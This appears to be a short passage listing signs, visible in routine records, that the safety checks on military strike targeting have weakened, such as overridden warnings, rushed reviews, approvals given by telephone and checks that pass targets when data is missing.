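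Some faults show up in ordinary records, without a special test:

- Officers override nearly every warning of one type, and nobody has asked whether they are right.
- A check has not stopped anything for a year. There may have been nothing to stop, or somebody may have disconnected it. One planted error would settle the question.
- Nobody can name the person who owns a check, meaning the one who keeps its data current and answers for its mistakes. Senator Kaine had to ask the Pentagon what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern. Owners can also disappear, as when the Pentagon dissolved the civilian protection mission that ProPublica describes.
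- Two checks always agree. They may both be excellent, but they may also be reading the same record.
- Review times fall as the queue grows. If reviewers take 20 minutes per target on a quiet day and two on a busy one, the check is weakest when the force attacks most.
- Answers arrive too late to use. A perfect count of the people on the road is useless to the missile at 14:23:55.
- Crews often get approval by telephone because the official route is too slow. The approval record may then describe an attack that differs from the one they carry out.
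- A check passes a target when its data is missing.
- The drone operator, the headquarters and the ship's crew give different answers when asked what the missile will do if it loses its link.
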